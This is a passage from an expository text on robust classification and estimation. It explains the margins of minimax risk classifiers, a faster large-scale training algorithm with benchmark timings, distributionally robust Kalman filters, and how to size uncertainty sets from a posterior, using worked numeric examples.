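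As the margin grows to .10, the classifier stays the same but its guaranteed error rises to .45. Beyond .10, it classifies every high reading by coin toss, even though 70% of the people with high readings in the sample were ill. Beyond .15, it doesn't use the test result at all.

The choice of functions matters as much as the margins. Suppose the classes are equally common and have the same mean, but one is more spread out. If the functions record only the class shares and means, the set includes distributions in which the classes are identical, and the best guaranteed error is .50. To improve on that, the designer has to add a function that measures spread. The method avoids a prior but still depends on the designer's judgement about what distinguishes the classes.

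### How wide should the margins be?

If the designer wants the set to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, statistical theory gives suitable margins. Mazuelas and his co-authors build the functions from a list of F features, each paired with each of K classes. If no function's values span a range of more than 2C, a sufficient margin is

> λ = C √( 2 log(2FK/δ) / n )

In the medical example, F and K are both 2 and C is ½. For 95% confidence, the margin is .05 with 1,000 people and .16 with 100. A sample of 100 therefore can't guarantee a result better than a coin toss, even though the typical error in each of the four shares is less than .05. The margin is this wide because the formula has to hold for every possible distribution and for all four shares at once.

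Mazuelas and colleagues therefore recommend narrower margins for training. In most of their experiments they used .3 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical difference between a sample average and the true one. The true distribution may then be outside the set, but the worst-case error can still be a useful estimate. They prove that

> true error ≤ worst-case error + Σ over i of ( |true average of Φᵢ − τᵢ| − λᵢ ) |μᵢ|

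so the estimate is not far too low unless the margins are much smaller than the actual errors in the averages. A designer who needs a firm guarantee can train with narrow margins and then calculate the classifier's worst error with wide ones.

They tested the method on ten public data sets, using the worst-case error to choose one of the classifier's settings. The average error was .174 for the non-randomised version and .197 for the randomised version. A support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, which needs ten times as many training runs, averaged .171. The worst-case error was typically within about .05 of the true error for the randomised version and .1 for the non-randomised version.

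A competing worst-case method averaged .209. It uses an uncertainty set based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The researchers fixed the set's size in advance, and the method might have done better if they had tuned it.

Theory also favours sets based on averages when there are many features. With n training examples and d features, the gap in the known error guarantees shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for Wasserstein sets and n^(−1/2) for minimax risk classifiers, which use sets based on averages. With ten features, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as much data for Wasserstein sets and four times as much for minimax risk classifiers. The error of a minimax risk classifier approaches the Bayes error if its list of functions is rich enough and keeps growing.

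A designer with a prior can often estimate a classifier's error much more precisely than a worst-case guarantee does from the same sample. In the medical example with 1,000 people and a uniform prior on the four shares, the Bayesian estimate of the error is .251, with a standard deviation of .014, while the worst-case guarantee is .35.

### Larger data sets

Training was slow at first. Most classifiers minimise an average over the training examples, so each training step can use just a few of them. The function φ instead involves a maximum over all examples and all sets of classes. With ten classes, each example adds 1,023 constraints, and with 100 classes it adds about 10³⁰.

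In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) first solve a reduced problem with a small selection of constraints and functions. They then add the constraints that the solution violates most and the functions that would improve it most, and solve the problem again. To find the most violated constraint for an example, they sort the classes by score and add them to a set one at a time for as long as this increases the violation, which avoids checking every set of classes.

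If no remaining constraint or function violates its condition, the solution is exact. Otherwise, the sizes of the largest violations bound how far the calculated worst-case error can be from the correct one.

The researchers tested the algorithm on seven data sets with two classes and seven with more than two. The next table gives some of the results, with the faster of two older algorithms for comparison. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and rcv1 of news articles.

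| Data set | Classes | Older algorithm (seconds) | New algorithm (seconds) | Worst-case error | Actual error | Support vector machine's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 2 | 70 | 7 | .06 | .04 | .02 |
| House16 | 2 | 94 | 7 | .27 | .26 | .25 |
| Cats vs dogs | 2 | 200 | 29 | .21 | .01 | .02 |
| rcv1 | 2 | 21,000 | 8,100 | .19 | .04 | .03 |
| MNIST | 10 | 180,000 | 2,500 | .41 | .05 | .06 |
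| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 120,000 | 4,200 | .57 | .17 | No result |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | No result | 97,000 | .66 | .55 | No result |

On MNIST, the new algorithm took about 40 minutes instead of two days. On CIFAR-10, the older algorithm ended with an error of .90, which is no better than guessing. The new algorithm needed more than two hours for the text dataset rcv1, while a specialised algorithm for support vector machines took about four minutes.

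The worst-case error was close to the actual error for the pulsar and house data, but far above it for most of the image data. One reason may be that Bondugula and colleagues set the margins to .01 standard deviations, which for MNIST is more than two standard errors and about eight times as wide as in the main 2023 experiments. The two errors also seem to be for different versions of the classifier, because the worst-case error applies to the randomised version and the actual error to the version that always picks the top-scoring label.

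With 70,000 digit images, a designer can check the classifier more simply by holding out 10,000 for testing. By the holdout formula given earlier, the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true error would be at most .005. The worst-case error is more useful when data are too scarce to set any aside, and it can also help when the designer has estimates of the averages but no representative test sample.

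### Kalman filters with a set around the estimated noise

Engineers who use a Kalman filter often estimate the noise distributions from limited data. In *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filter*, Jang, Hakobyan and Yang (2025) centre an uncertainty set on each of the estimated distributions for the hidden vector's starting value, the process noise and the observation noise. Each set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance θ of the estimate. Here, the distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

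For two Gaussians in one dimension with the same mean, this distance is the difference between their standard deviations. If the estimated noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 and θ is 0.5, the worst-case noise has a standard deviation of 2.

In the earlier example with one signal value and two possible noise levels, that would raise the noise variance from the average of 2.25 to 4, and so lower the gain from the IBR value of .308 to the minimax value of .2. A smaller θ would give a gain between the two.

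Jang and colleagues prove that if the estimated distributions are Gaussian, the worst-case distributions are also Gaussian and have the same means. Shifting a mean would use up part of the allowed distance but raise the error less than changing the covariance would. The robust filter is therefore the ordinary Kalman filter for the worst-case covariances. The engineer finds these covariances by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose unknowns are matrices.

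If the system's equations and the estimated noise do not change over time, solving a single optimization problem in advance gives a constant gain. The filter then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

A robust filter can give the observations at least as much weight as a non-robust filter does. Suppose random noise changes a hidden value at each step, and both this noise and the observation noise have an estimated standard deviation of 1. The next table gives the long-run results for different values of θ.

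| θ for process noise | θ for observation noise | Robust gain | Robust filter's error, estimate right | Robust filter's error, worst case | Ordinary filter's error, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .62 | .62 | .62 | .62 |
| 0 | .5 | .48 | .69 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| .5 | 0 | .75 | .67 | .75 | .83 |
| .5 | .5 | .62 | .62 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The robust filter gives the observations less weight if only the observation noise is uncertain, and more weight if only the process noise is uncertain. If both are equally uncertain, the two effects cancel and the ordinary filter is robust. The engineer therefore has to consider the ratio of the two distances as well as their overall size.

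Jang and colleagues also prove that the covariance of the robust filter's error always lies between those of two ordinary Kalman filters, which the engineer can calculate beforehand. They also show that, under suitable conditions, the gain settles to the constant value from the single program. With that gain, the estimation error remains stable, and in the long run no other filter has a lower worst-case mean squared error.

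The newer design places its sets around the noise because some earlier designs, which placed them around the system's predicted state, can protect needlessly against predictions that the system could never produce. It is still limited by its assumptions that the system's equations are known and that the noise at different times is independent. An earlier frequency-domain method allows for noise that is correlated over time, but its filter generally can't be run without an approximation.

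### Choosing the size of the set

A posterior can also determine the size of the uncertainty set, which combines the Bayesian and worst-case approaches. In the earlier disease example with means of 0 and 2, if 5 people in a random sample of 50 have the disease and the prior on its prevalence is uniform, the central 95% of the posterior runs from 4% to 21%. Minimising the worst-case error over this interval gives a threshold of 1.65, compared with 2.02 for minimising the average error over the whole posterior.

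| Rule | Threshold | Average error under the posterior | Error if 21% have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 2.02 | .078 | .126 |
| Lowest worst case over the 95% interval | 1.65 | .086 | .117 |

The worst-case rule raises the average error by .008 and lowers it by .009 at the upper end of the interval. With 50 cases in a sample of 500, the interval narrows to about 8% to 13% and the thresholds move closer together, to 1.95 and 2.09.

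In this example the uniform prior has very little effect. An exact 95% confidence interval, which uses no prior, runs from 3% to 22%. A posterior is more useful when the designer has earlier knowledge. For example, combining the 50 new patients with a prior worth 100 earlier patients, 10 of whom had the disease, would narrow the interval to about 6% to 15%. But if those earlier patients came from a different kind of clinic, the interval could exclude the true share of patients with the disease.

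A set built from the sample can also include distributions nobody had thought of. In the earlier example with the omitted state C, the Bayesian designer ended up with an error of .50. Suppose instead that we have a sample of 1,000 people from C whose frequencies match C's probabilities exactly. With margins of .05, the minimax risk classifier is "1 then 0", which is the Bayes classifier for C. Its error is guaranteed to be at most .40, and its true error is .30.

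However, margins based on sampling error protect only against an unrepresentative sample, not against later changes in the population. The minimax risk classifier in the example, "0 then 1", had a guaranteed error of .35, but its error would be .70 if the population later changed to C. To guard against such changes, the designer has to widen the uncertainty set in advance, but cannot determine from the original sample how much to widen it.
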